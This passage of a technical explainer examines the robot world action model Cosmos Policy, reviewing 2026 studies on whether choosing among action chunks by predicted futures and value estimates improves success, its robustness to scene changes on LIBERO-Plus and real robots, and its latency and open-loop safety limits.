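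Kim and colleagues don't say whether the positions overlap. The bowl scores show that they ran direct mode again for this test, because a score of 49 over at least seven attempts means at least 18 missed candies, and Cosmos Policy missed only 13 in all 25 bowl trials of the main comparison. Either the positions were new, or the researchers repeated the hardest of the old ones and the robot did worse than before. The bag's direct-mode score of 70 fits either new positions or a selection of the old ones.

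Even if every position was new, the planning model may have been trained on the same type of scene. The rollouts include 30 attempts with the blue bag and 50 from the out-of-distribution bowl positions, neither of which appears in the demonstrations. If the planning test used such scenes, they were out-of-distribution for the policy model but not for the planning model. The gain would then show that planning helps after a few dozen recorded attempts in a new kind of scene, but not whether it helps the first time the robot encounters one.

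Other researchers can't easily settle this from the public data. Nvidia released the planning model's weights, but the description of its ALOHA data, *ALOHA-Cosmos-Policy*, lists only the 185 successful demonstrations, not the 648 rollouts.

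## Do the predicted futures help it choose better actions?

On a real robot, nobody can check whether planning mode picked the best of its eight chunks, because carrying out one moves the bag and the other seven can no longer be tried from the same position. A simulator can save a state and return to it. *Beyond Visual Quality*, a September 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues at Oxford, Purdue and UWE Bristol, used this to test how well Cosmos Policy's predictions guide its choices in RoboCasa. Better choices sometimes existed, but choosing by the model's value estimates rarely picked them out. Later experiments suggest that better choices were also less common than the paper's figures imply.

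### Replaying the same decision

The researchers recorded three attempts at each of four tasks: opening a door, closing a door, moving an object from the counter to the sink, and turning off the stove. They saved the simulator's state at the first four decisions of each attempt, which gave 48 states. For each state, the network generated 16 candidate chunks from different starting noise.

For each candidate, they then restored the saved state, had the arm carry out the first 16 of the chunk's 32 commands, and let Cosmos Policy finish the attempt in direct mode. The later decisions used the same sequence of random seeds for every candidate. This produced 768 completed attempts, each a success or a failure.

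With these outcomes, one can work out how a perfect chooser would do, meaning one that picks a successful candidate whenever there is one. No robot could use it, because it has to know the outcomes in advance, but it sets an upper bound: no scoring rule can do better with the same candidates and outcomes. Its lead over random choice is

H = (1/N) · Σ (1 − qₜ),

where N is the number of states, qₜ is the share of candidates that succeed at state t, and the sum covers only states with both successful and failed candidates. Elsewhere the choice makes no difference.

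Only 6 of the 48 states had both successful and failed candidates. All 16 candidates succeeded at 32 states, and all 16 failed at 10. In the six mixed states, 17.7% of the candidates succeeded on average, so H is 6/48 × (1 − 0.177), or 10.3 percentage points.

A larger test sampled one decision from a random point in each of 64 new attempts at the same tasks. This time the arm carried out all 32 commands, so it reached the moment shown in the predicted images. The table gives success rates in percent.

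| | 48 early decisions, half chunks | 64 decisions, full chunks |
|---|---|---|
| States with both outcomes | 6 | 13 |
| Random choice | 68.9 | 50.2 |
| Highest value from Cosmos Policy | 66.7 | 51.6 |
| Predicted image most similar to the current one | 68.8 | 50.0 |
| Most progress according to a vision-language model | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Perfect chooser | 79.2 | 59.4 |

In the smaller test, choosing by value never picked a successful candidate in the six mixed states. Random choice would have picked one in only one of the six on average, so this doesn't show that choosing by value is worse than chance. Four of the six states also come from a single attempt at turning off the stove. Without that attempt, the perfect chooser's lead falls from 10.3 to 4.0 points.

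In the larger test, choosing the candidate with the highest value gained 1.4 of the 9.2 available points, with a 95% range from −2.8 to +5.8. Even that small gain depends on how a tie is broken. Several candidates tied for the highest value at one state, and choosing among them at random lowers the score from 51.6% to 50.3%.

Yuan and colleagues also had the robot choose among candidate actions during full attempts at all 24 RoboCasa tasks. It succeeded 66.8% of the time when it picked the highest-valued of four candidates at every decision, compared with 65.9% when the network generated only one. The difference ranged from −1.5 to +3.2 points when they resampled the tasks, so it can't be distinguished from zero, though a moderate benefit remains possible. Sixteen other selection rules, based on qualities such as sharpness, image consistency and apparent progress, gave success rates between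 64.3% and 66.7%.

### Three ways a choice can fail

Choosing between candidate actions can't help if they all lead to the same result. If the results differ, the predicted images may not show the difference. For example, two action chunks might both end with the gripper on the stove knob, but only one grip might be firm enough to turn it. Even if the images do show the difference, the score may rank the candidates wrongly.

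Replaying the candidates shows which ones really succeed, which separates the first problem from the other two. In 42 of 48 states in one test and 51 of 64 in the other, no candidate was better than the others. In the remaining states, the value did little or no better than chance, but the experiment can't establish whether the images or the score were to blame. To find out, the researchers would have needed the real camera images that followed each candidate, which they had not kept.

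The candidates were hard to tell apart. In a separate check, the variation among candidate actions at one decision was less than 0.5% of the variation across all decisions. The predicted images differed by an average of 0.6% per pixel, and the typical spread in value was 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Making the movements more varied did not fix this, since movements can differ numerically without any of them turning the knob. From 32 candidates per state, Yuan and colleagues picked the four that differed most from each other. The average difference between movements was about a third larger than among the first four candidates, but a perfect chooser still succeeded at 72.9% of states.

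### How much was luck?

A perfect chooser of this kind benefits from luck as well as from good candidates. Suppose each of the 16 candidates leads to success one time in five. At least one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%, so the perfect chooser scores 97% and random choice 20%, even though no candidate is better than another. Giving all candidates the same later random seeds doesn't remove this luck, because each chunk leaves the arm in a slightly different position and the attempts then diverge.

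Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, therefore completed each candidate several times. They define the real advantage as

O* = maxᵢ pᵢ − mean(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that candidate i leads to success. They estimated it by choosing the best candidate from some of its completions and scoring that choice on a different one.

On three RoboCasa tasks, they first ran each candidate action to the end of the task once, and choosing the best gave a gain of 12.3 points, similar to the Oxford study's. They then ran each candidate four more times. Choosing by one outcome per candidate, and scoring the choice on that same outcome, appeared to gain 10.2 points. Choosing by three outcomes and scoring on the fourth gained only 0.9. About 98% of the variation between candidates depended on the random seeds used later in the run.

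Three outcomes are too few to identify the best candidate reliably, so a good rule could gain more than 0.9 points. On LIBERO-Plus, Gao and colleagues completed each of Cosmos Policy's candidates 17 times. The best estimates put the real advantage at 24% to 52% of the apparent 7.9 points, or roughly 2 to 4 points per decision. These gains could add up over an attempt, but the Oxford figures clearly overstate what a better score could achieve at a single decision.

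A separate RoboCasa experiment had a similar result. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared eight candidates at each of 263 states, running each candidate to the end twice. At 82% of the states, all the outcomes were the same. Choosing with hindsight was 1.4 points better than choosing at random, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Choosing by value was 1.66 points worse than choosing at random, mostly because of one task, turning on the stove. Without that task, it was still 0.77 points worse.

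Liu and colleagues also found a fault in RoboCasa's rendering software that can turn the camera images into a jumbled mosaic without an error message. The fault is rare in direct mode but much more frequent when the robot plans, so comparing the two modes without checking the images could make planning look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues checked for it, as did Gao and colleagues, who describe what appears to be the same fault.

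### What the value estimate misses

To find out whether the predicted images or the score was at fault, Gao and colleagues needed candidates whose results differed more. They took the chunk that Cosmos Policy would have carried out and shifted the hand's path by about 2 to 10 centimetres in each of six directions. On three of the four RoboCasa tasks, a good choice among these versions would beat the original chunk by 11 to 16 points. With the largest shifts, the average version did 7 to 14 points worse than the original.

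They then fitted a linear model that uses the network's internal features for the future images to predict which candidate will succeed. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.19 with the real ranking, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The same method applied to images of what really happened gave 0.15, and ranking by the network's own value gave 0.01.

For these shifted chunks, the predictions were therefore about as informative as the real images, but the value did not reflect that information. A correlation of 0.19 is still weak. The test also provides little evidence about the nearly identical candidates that Cosmos Policy normally generates, whose differences may be too small to show up in any image.

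Gao and colleagues retrained the RoboCasa value on 1,200 rollouts, following the method Kim and colleagues had used for planning. The probability that it gave a higher value to a state from a successful attempt than to one from a failed attempt rose from 53% to about 90%, but its ranking of ordinary candidates at the same decision still had almost no relation to their outcomes.

The likely reason is that value training mostly compares very different states. A network can learn that an open bag is better than one on the floor without learning which of two similar pulls will keep hold of the slider. Planning requires it to distinguish between such similar actions. Gao and colleagues suggest training a score directly on the different outcomes of candidate actions from the same state.

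### Why did planning help on the real robot?

Kim and colleagues' average gain of 12.5 points on ALOHA is much larger than any gain from using the value in RoboCasa. The results are compatible because the tests differed. Yuan and colleagues used the value from the released RoboCasa model and did not reproduce the planning model retrained on rollouts. They also tested a different robot on different tasks. Kim and colleagues chose starting positions where direct mode struggled.

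The result with 1,200 rollouts weakens the case for retraining, the obvious explanation for the difference. The tasks may matter more, because small differences between chunks can decide whether the ziploc bag's slider slips. Part of the gain could also come from chance, or from test scenes that resembled the planning model's training data.

An experiment on ALOHA could separate these explanations. From the same difficult starting positions, none of them used for the rollouts, the robot would attempt the bag in four ways:

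- direct mode
- a random choice among eight chunks
- a choice by the original model's value
- a choice by the retrained planning model

Direct mode and random choice should score about the same. If only the retrained model beats them, retraining matters. If the original value does as well as the retrained model, the task is the more likely explanation. If neither beats them, the published gain probably came from chance or from familiar positions.

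The test would need about 90 attempts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 12.5 points, if scores vary by 30 points from one attempt to the next. A full-length attempt at the bag with planning takes about two and a half minutes, so each planning method would need roughly four hours of robot time, plus time to reset the table. To learn whether the candidates differ, researchers would also have to return the bag to the same position and repeat each chunk several times, but outside a simulator they could only reproduce the position approximately.

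### Other rules for choosing

Several groups have looked for a better signal than the value. Zhao, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification*, check whether the predicted images from two cameras fit together in three dimensions. A separate vision model estimates the depth of each point in the main camera's image. It also computes the depth that these points should have according to the wrist camera's image. The score is the average of

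|log(d_wrist / d_main)|,

and the robot carries out the chunk with the lowest score. If one predicted image shows the gripper touching a mug and the other shows a gap, the depths disagree and the chunk scores badly. The rule needs no additional training, but it can't detect a failure that both cameras show consistently.

In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) average the predicted futures of all candidate actions and choose the action whose prediction is closest to that average. They reason that averaging cancels individual errors, so the average should be closer to what will happen. This method favours the most typical prediction, which is a poor guide when most candidates would fail.

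In *World-Coherent Decoding*, Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested a selection rule on LingBot-VA, which generates a future and then the actions. The rule favors futures to which the model assigns high probability and actions that change little during denoising. After each chunk of actions, the method compares the predicted images with the real ones, and a small extra network learns from the mismatch which predictions are reliable.

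Gao and colleagues use one small model to estimate whether Cosmos Policy's own action chunk will fail. A second model chooses among twelve shifted versions of that chunk only if failure seems likely. The table compares success rates in percent.

| Rule | Model | Test | Without choosing | With choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between cameras | Cosmos Policy | RoboCasa | 66.3 | 68.4 |
| Agreement between cameras | Cosmos Policy | LIBERO, Long suite | 97.5 | 99.3 |
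| Closest to the average future | Cosmos Policy | RoboCasa | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| Closest to the average future | LingBot-VA | RoboTwin, fixed scenes | 90.2 | 93.0 |
| Likely futures and steady actions | LingBot-VA | RoboTwin, varied scenes, standard training | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| Likely futures and steady actions | LingBot-VA | RoboTwin, varied scenes, less varied training | 55.8 | 60.9 |
| Shift the chunk if failure is likely | Cosmos Policy | LIBERO-Plus, tasks used to train the rule | 76.9 | 81.6 |
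| Shift the chunk if failure is likely | Cosmos Policy | LIBERO-Plus, tasks new to the rule | 62.6 | 69.8 |

The gain from the average future on RoboCasa is too small to count as evidence, because each score comes from 1,200 trials and has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues reimplemented the rule and got a similar gain of 0.8 points with Cosmos Policy. With X-WAM, another world action model, the rule lowered success on RoboCasa from 80.8% to 77.4%.

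The evidence is stronger for choosing actions by agreement between cameras. Zhao and colleagues give a 95% range of +0.6 to +7.3 points for the gain from this method on RoboCasa, and it raised average success in all five combinations of model and benchmark they tested. Choosing among the same eight candidates by Cosmos Policy's own value gave 66.1% success, slightly below the 66.3% without any choice. Ruan and colleagues found that choosing by the value raised success by 0.8 points. Together with the 0.9-point change in the Oxford study, these results suggest that choosing by the value changes success on RoboCasa by a point or less.

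Adding more candidates doesn't reliably help. On RoboCasa, the score for camera agreement was 68.4% with eight candidates and 68.2% with sixteen. Zhao and colleagues also looked for false picks, where the rule chose a future that had mistakenly scored much better than an almost identical one. These rose from 7% with two candidates to 12% with eight and 32% with sixteen.

The gains from shifting chunks are the largest for Cosmos Policy. Gao and colleagues set their criteria for success before collecting the test data. Most of the benefit came when the arm started from an unusual position, where success rose from 65.1% to 75.8%. When only the layout of the objects changed, success fell slightly, from 88.6% to 87.4%. Training the rule took about 30,000 simulated attempts that branched from saved states, which nobody could collect in the same way on a real robot.

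It is also unclear how much predicting the future helps this rule choose better movements. On the training tasks, a version that ranked the shifts using only the current scene and the direction of each shift gained 1.9 points per decision. The full version, which also used the predicted future, gained 2.5, but the difference was within the margin of error. For tasks new to the rule, the offline comparison was too uncertain to show which version was better.

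### Judging another policy's proposals

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) show in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* that predictions can help considerably when the goal is close. They combined the VLA π0 with a separate world model on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for one arm. The world model predicts numerical features of the future scene instead of images. At each step, π0 proposed eight action sequences, the world model predicted their results, and the robot began executing the sequence whose predicted result was closest to a target.

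Across 16 tasks, this raised success from 65% to 77%. An untrained world model with the same targets and candidates did worse than π0 alone, so the gain depended on what the model had learned about movement. On seven tasks with room for improvement, the learned model's predictions produced 82% of the gain that the simulator's own predictions did.

The targets helped the robot a good deal because they were intermediate stages from an expert's successful solution of the same episode, which a robot facing a new task would not have. Alrasheed and colleagues also tested planning five steps ahead with the simulator as a perfect world model. Success fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. The planner scored each movement by its distance to the target, but a movement can be right without immediately bringing the robot closer. For example, an arm may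 have to move around a mug before it can grasp the handle.

Cosmos Policy also looks only one chunk ahead, but it uses a value instead of the distance to a target. In principle, the value can reflect the progress made by moving around the mug. Its weakness at ranking similar movements is therefore especially serious, because even perfect predicted images would not correct it.

How much the predictions help also depends on the quality of the proposed actions. On variants of familiar Meta-World tasks, the world model raised π0's success rate from 25% to 49%. On tasks with new objects or motions, the success rate stayed near zero with or without the world model, because π0 rarely proposed a movement that would work.

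## Does it still work when the scene changes?

With or without planning, Cosmos Policy can only propose movements it learned from demonstrations with particular cameras, lamps and tabletops. Several groups have tested it after changing such conditions, mostly in simulation. It performs well under new lighting and worst when the arm starts in an unfamiliar position. Its overall success rate on the main benchmark ranges from 71.5% to 82.2% across studies. In one independent test on a real robot, its success rate fell from 60% to 20% when conditions changed.

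### 10,030 altered tasks

The main benchmark is LIBERO-Plus, for which Fei and colleagues made 10,030 altered versions of the 40 LIBERO tasks. As *LoopVLA* (2026) describes them, the alterations are of seven kinds:

- the camera views the scene from elsewhere
- the arm starts in a different position
- the instruction has different wording
- the lighting changes
- the background has different textures
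- noise corrupts the images
- the objects have a different layout

Researchers usually train a policy on the original LIBERO demonstrations only, then run each altered task in LIBERO-Plus once, as *RoboSeed* (2026) does. The standard error is about 0.4 points for the overall score and about one point for the 1,537 tasks with reworded instructions. Some papers run only a subset of the tasks. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* ran 1,506 of them (15%), so its scores have a standard error of a little over one point.

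### Three measurements that disagree

In March, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos Policy with its released weights and official code in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, and it succeeded in 82.2% of trials. In June, Lin and colleagues reported 79.7% from their own run. In November, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) listed it at 71.5% in *ResWAM*. The table gives success rates in percent, along with those for π0.5 in the March and November papers.

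| Change | Cosmos Policy, March | Cosmos Policy, June | Cosmos Policy, November | π0.5, March | π0.5, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 43.2 |
| Starting position of the arm | 63.3 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| Language | 81.7 | 89.6 | 86.3 | 85.6 | 71.1 |
| Light | 96.5 | 97.7 | 90.9 | 96.9 | 92.8 |
| Background | 88.9 | 85.7 | 77.5 | 94.6 | 86.2 |
| Noise | 92.7 | 87.3 | 75.6 | 89.7 | 48.0 |
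| Layout | 82.2 | 83.7 | 65.2 | 85.7 | 79.4 |
| All | 82.2 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 85.7 | 65.8 |

Chance can't explain a gap of 10.7 points. Differences in training data don't appear to explain it either, since all three studies describe a policy trained only on the original LIBERO tasks. The March and June totals are close, but the results differ by 12.3 points on the arm's starting position and by 7.9 points in the other direction on language, far more than two runs of the same weights under the same conditions should.

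Different weights are a plausible cause of the gap. Fei and colleagues tested a version of π0 that scored 94.2% on LIBERO and 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Zhang and colleagues tested another version, written in a different software framework, that scored 91.3% and 69.4%. Policies with similar scores on the original tasks can therefore score very differently on the altered ones. If Fan and colleagues' figure comes from a retrained copy of Cosmos Policy, that alone might account for the gap.

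Their paper doesn't state which weights produced it or who ran the test. At least some of their table comes from earlier work. The rows for Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA are identical to those in *Faster-WAM*, an August paper by Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), who had taken them from others. Fan and colleagues timed every model with ten denoising steps, while Cosmos Policy normally uses five on LIBERO. But the number of steps hardly affected Cosmos Policy's success on RoboCasa, so the gap remains unexplained.

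The March figure has the clearest source, and the June run comes within three points of it, so a success rate of about 80% is the best estimate for the released model. Fan and colleagues' own model, ResWAM, leads their comparison with 81.1%, but it would have come third if they had used the March figures for π0.5 and Cosmos Policy.

### Which changes cause trouble

In all three studies, Cosmos Policy does best when the lighting changes and worst when the arm's starting position changes. The second result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that shifted action chunks helped most from unusual starting positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge from video is of limited use when the geometry of a scene changes.

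That may be true of Cosmos Policy, but other models built on video generators handle this change well. LingBot-VA succeeds in 83.0% of these trials and GE-Act, another world action model, in 77.0%. Both had trained on large robot datasets, which may have included arms in many more positions. But training on such data doesn't guarantee a high success rate, since π0 also did so and succeeded in only 40.8% of trials in its better run.

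Zhang and colleagues also found that the images Cosmos Policy predicts stayed accurate when the lighting changed or the input was noisy, and the model removed the noise from the moving arm. With some unusual backgrounds, the predicted scene became distorted and its colours inconsistent. The researchers expect such errors to lead to worse movements, but they didn't measure whether the failed trials were the ones with distorted predictions.

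A policy that copes with changed light in simulation may still struggle with it on a real robot. In *Robust-WAM*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained GE-Act under white light to put a carrot on bread, put a kiwi in a basket and stack cups, then tested it under purple and cyan light. Its success rate fell from 80.0% in 75 trials under white light to 57.3% in 150 trials under the other colors, although it had scored 95.4% with changed light in the LIBERO-Plus simulation. Yan and colleagues blame the encoder that compresses video for these models. It is trained to preserve texture and lighting, so a change in appearance also changes the numbers from which the policy computes its movements. They didn't test Cosmos Policy, but it uses the same kind of encoder.

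### Reworded instructions

Cosmos Policy succeeds in 82% to 90% of trials with reworded instructions, but this doesn't establish that it understands language well. The rewording leaves the task unchanged, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction if it recognises the scene and repeats the movement it learned there. Lin and colleagues, citing Fei and colleagues, therefore treat the language score only as a sanity check.

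With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of trials on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite, where it scores 97.9% with the original wording. All ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. The model had evidently learned to tell the ten original instructions apart without learning much about what other sentences mean.

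Cosmos Policy must be using its instructions to some extent, because it scores 98.2% on the original Goal suite. But a policy that succeeded in 98% of reworded trials on the other three suites and only 50% on Goal would average about 86%, which is in the range of Cosmos Policy's scores. Judging how well it handles new wording would require its score on the reworded Goal trials alone.

### Can video replace robot data?

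Zhang and colleagues conclude that world action models achieve strong robustness with simpler training than VLAs. In their study, π0.5 beat Cosmos Policy by 3.5 points, with much of the gap coming from tests that changed the arm's starting position, but π0.5 needed far more training. Its developers had trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, data from many other robots, and web data for tasks such as describing images. Cosmos Policy went directly from training on general video to training on about 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations.

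Cosmos Policy is the only good example of this conclusion in the study. Zhang and colleagues tested two other world action models, but LingBot-VA had trained on about 16,000 hours of robot recordings and GE-Act on about 3,000. Their other main result compares LingBot-VA with π0.5 on a version of RoboTwin 2.0 that they altered in the same seven ways. LingBot-VA succeeded in 74.2% of trials and π0.5 in 58.6%, a lead of 15.6 points. LingBot-VA already led by 13.7 points on the unaltered tasks (92.1% to 78.4%), so its lead grew by only 1.9 points when the scene changed.

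All the authors worked at Huawei, and five later co-wrote *Faster-WAM*, so the group builds world action models itself. They chose models with public weights that fitted the two benchmarks, and took some of the VLA scores from other papers. They left out DreamZero, a much larger world action model, because retraining it would have been very expensive and its slow start-up made thousands of trials impractical. These practical reasons are sensible, but the resulting sample was small and uneven.

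Later papers add more results. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the highest score in the table below, which includes π0.5 for comparison. A range means that papers report different scores.

| Model | Large robot dataset before LIBERO? | LIBERO-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Motus | Yes | 44.0 |
| Fast-WAM | No | 49.7–51.5 |
| LingBot-VA | Yes | 69.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | No | 71.5–82.2 |
| LaWAM | Yes | 76.6 |
| Faster-WAM | No | 78.3 |
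| GE-Act | Yes | 78.0–80.3 |
| ResWAM | No | 81.1 |
| ΔWAM | No | 87.8 |
| π0.5 (VLA) | Yes | 65.8–85.7 |

Ma and colleagues point out that GE-Act used a separate set of weights for each suite, which makes its score hard to compare with theirs.

The table supports the half of the Huawei conclusion that says a policy can become robust without a large robot dataset. Four of the models without one reach 78% or more in at least one study. But starting from a video model doesn't ensure robustness. Fast-WAM and Faster-WAM both start from Wan2.2 and score about the same on the original LIBERO tasks, yet they differ by 27 points on the altered ones. Faster-WAM's action network is much smaller, with a single layer, and receives the instruction and joint positions only through the video model. Ma and colleagues think that a large action network can overfit to the few robot demonstrations and lose some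 of the video model's generality.

A policy doesn't need a video generator either. ResWAM starts from a vision-language model and learns to predict how the features of the camera images will change. It also takes much less computation to train. Fan and colleagues count 2.7 trillion operations per training sample for ResWAM and 29.3 trillion for Cosmos Policy. Cosmos Policy also went through about three times as many samples, so its LIBERO training took roughly 33 times as much computation. Training Cosmos Policy is simpler than training π0.5, with fewer stages and datasets, but it still takes a lot of computation.

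Lin and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a video model's predictions help in changed scenes. World Pilot, their combination of Cosmos Policy with the VLA ABot-M0, scored 84.7% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 80.5% for ABot-M0 alone. When the camera was moved, World Pilot scored 82.8%, compared with 60.4% for ABot-M0 and 69.6% for Cosmos Policy. When the arm started in a different position, World Pilot scored 60.6%, below ABot-M0's 67.9%, so it seems to have also inherited Cosmos Policy's main weakness. Even the original video model, which had never learned any robot actions, raised ABot-M0's overall score to 82.6% by supplying only the predicted future.

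### Does it handle the right objects?

A success rate doesn't show whether a robot knocked over a bottle on the way to the bowl. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven policies on the original LIBERO tasks, measuring how smoothly the arm moved, how far the target object got towards its goal, and how far other objects moved. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.0% of 2,000 trials.

Cosmos Policy barely moved other objects. By the end of a trial, they had moved on average about one-nineteenth as far as they did with π0.5. Cosmos Policy's movements were slightly smoother than π0.5's within each chunk of actions, but jumped more between chunks.

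Mai and colleagues link this careful handling to predicting the future, but their results only partly support the link. LingBot-VA, which generates a future before it acts, disturbed other objects about 14 times as much as Cosmos Policy, and Fast-WAM disturbed them as much as π0.5 did. VLA-JEPA came close to Cosmos Policy, although it predicts the future only during training. The object measurements also seem incomplete, because they register a grasp in only 52.5% of Cosmos Policy's trials even though it completed 98% of its tasks.

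They then analysed the networks with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. A classifier sorted the features into those tied to particular episodes or objects ("memorised"), those that reflect the present, and those that relate to the future ("predictive"). In the part of Cosmos Policy that processes the current images, the classifier labelled 83.7% of features as memorised and 2.7% as predictive. For π0.5, the figures were 64.1% and 1.2%.

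Networks with more memorised features don't always do worse in new scenes, judging by their LIBERO-Plus scores. Only 10.3% of LingBot-VA's features for current images counted as memorised, yet it scored 69.5%, below all three measurements of Cosmos Policy.

Mai and colleagues call their evidence associative. The seven policies differ in size, training data and design as well as in how they predict the future, and any of these differences could affect how they handle objects. Causal evidence would require switching off the predictive features in a single policy and seeing whether it starts to bump into things.

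### A steep drop on a real robot

Lin and colleagues also tested Cosmos Policy on four tasks with a real robot arm. They collected 100 demonstrations per task and ran 20 trials in familiar conditions and 20 under each of two changes. The table gives Cosmos Policy's success rates in percent.

| Task | Familiar | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 65 | 30 (new colours) | 15 (different height) |
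| Fold a towel | 45 | 15 (different direction) | 10 (new towel) |
| Put fruit on a plate | 70 | 35 (new fruit) | 20 (different layout) |
| Close a container with its lid | 60 | 25 (new object) | 10 (lid in a different position) |

Cosmos Policy's average success rate fell from 60% to 20%. A single result from 20 trials has a standard error of about 10 points, but success fell in all eight comparisons. The other existing policies did no better. ABot-M0 fell from 60% to 19% and π0.5 from 43% to 11%. World Pilot fell less, from 81% to 66%.

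The decline on ALOHA was much smaller, but Kim and colleagues gave partial credit there, while Lin and colleagues counted only completed tasks. The scene changes also differed, and a new towel is hard to compare with a fuller ziploc bag.

Training may also matter. Lin and colleagues trained every policy for 10,000 updates with the same settings, while Kim and colleagues used 50,000 for ALOHA. π0.5 put fruit on a plate in 35% of familiar trials, but in Fan and colleagues' tests on another arm it put a cucumber on a plate in 87%. The shared settings may therefore have suited World Pilot better than its rivals. Training Cosmos Policy for longer on the same four tasks would show how much of the drop remains.

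## What limits its use on real robots, and how do later models differ?

Even when Cosmos Policy chooses the right movement, a real robot has to wait for it. Kim and colleagues timed how long the network takes to generate one action chunk on H100s:

| Mode | Processors | Denoising steps | Seconds per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, RoboCasa, fastest setting | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Direct, LIBERO and RoboCasa | 1 | 5 | 0.61 |
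| Direct, ALOHA | 1 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Planning, ALOHA | 8 | 100 per candidate | 4.9 |

A simulator can pause while the network computes, so the delay doesn't affect the scores on LIBERO and RoboCasa. The ALOHA robot stops for 0.95 seconds before every two seconds of movement, so its arms are idle about a third of the time. An attempt at the ziploc bag task that uses the full 44 seconds of movement takes about 65 seconds in total. In planning mode, the arms are idle 71% of the time.

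### Where the time goes

Most of the planning steps go into estimating values. For each of the eight candidates, the network runs ten denoising steps for the chunk, five for each of three predicted futures and five for each of 15 values:

10 + 3 · 5 + 15 · 5 = 100.

Estimating the values takes three quarters of these steps. With one value per future instead of five, each candidate would need 40 steps. If all steps take equally long, a decision would take about two seconds. Kim and colleagues don't report how well the robot would plan with fewer estimates.

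In direct mode, cutting the denoising steps from five to one makes the network almost four times as fast and barely changes its success rate on RoboCasa. Kim and colleagues don't report a one-step test on ALOHA, where an error of a few millimetres can make the gripper miss the slider.

Zhang and colleagues at Huawei report that world action models take at least 4.8 times as long as π0.5, a VLA, to make a single prediction. Skipping the future images reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. Fast-WAM and GigaWorld-Policy can both act without generating the future, with published times of 0.19 and 0.36 seconds, compared with 0.073 seconds for π0 on consumer hardware. These two world action models each use a video model with five billion parameters, so even a short prediction takes a lot of computation.

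### Moving without looking

Slow generation also limits how well a robot can react. On ALOHA, the robot carries out every chunk open-loop, meaning without using new sensor readings. The camera images are 0.95 seconds old when the arms start moving and almost three seconds old when the arms stop. With planning, the images are almost seven seconds old when the arms stop.

A bag on a conveyor belt moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel 9.5 centimetres during the pause and another 20 during the chunk. The four ALOHA tasks avoid this problem because the shirts, candies and bags stay still until the robot touches them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the delay makes their method hard to use for moving objects or for locomotion.

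If the robot carried out less of each chunk, it could look more often, but it would also pause more often. If it moved for one second at a time instead of two, it would be idle almost half the time.

Computing the next chunk while the arms are still moving could remove the pause, but the network would have to work from images taken before the previous chunk has finished. Zhang and colleagues say that LingBot-VA and Nvidia's DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter world action model, both compute chunks this way. In planning mode, the robot would still have to wait, because the search would take almost three seconds longer than the movement.

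Wrong predictions make open-loop movement a safety problem. *World Action Models*, a May 2026 survey by Wang, Shi and colleagues, lists safe deployment among the field's open challenges. The Decoder's article on the survey, *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, summarises the concern: a model that confidently predicts a wrong future can start a long chain of actions that is hard to stop.

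With Cosmos Policy, such a chain lasts at most one chunk before the network receives new images. The network may then repeat its mistake. In planning mode, a wrong prediction can directly determine what the robot does.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A model loses track of an obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. Cosmos Policy is vulnerable to this kind of failure because it has no memory of an obstacle that the robot's arms now hide, and it doesn't use new camera images until the action chunk ends.

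The Decoder reports that the survey also describes a safety benefit, because a robot could check its planned movements against physical rules before carrying them out. Cosmos Policy's predictions would be a weak basis for that check. They show only the end of the chunk, so a movement that would hit someone's hand partway through could look harmless. The network that proposes a bad movement may also wrongly predict that it will succeed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that predicted futures aren't necessarily accurate, geometrically feasible or physically safe.

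Checking a prediction is easier after the robot has carried out the actions. Ruan and colleagues do this by measuring how closely the predicted images match the real ones. A robot could stop when the two differ too much, which might save the rest of the task but would come too late to prevent a collision during those actions.

### Data, search and touch

Using Cosmos Policy on a different robot requires collecting demonstrations and retraining the model. Planning also requires recordings of attempts, and Kim and colleagues list the amount of data planning needs as a limitation.

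They suggest searching more than one chunk ahead, but a deeper search would rely on less certain predictions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* notes that predicted states become more prone to hallucination and accumulated error as the horizon grows. If the first predicted image wrongly shows the gripper holding the slider, every later prediction starts from that mistake.

Cameras also miss some information needed to handle objects. Wang and colleagues point out that models predicting only images lack cues from touch, force and deformation. A firm grip and a weak grip on the bag's slider can look almost identical. Engineers could probably add force readings to Cosmos Policy in another latent frame, as they did with the joint positions. But the original videos contained no such readings, so the network would have to learn what they mean from robot recordings.

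### From Cosmos Policy to Cosmos 3

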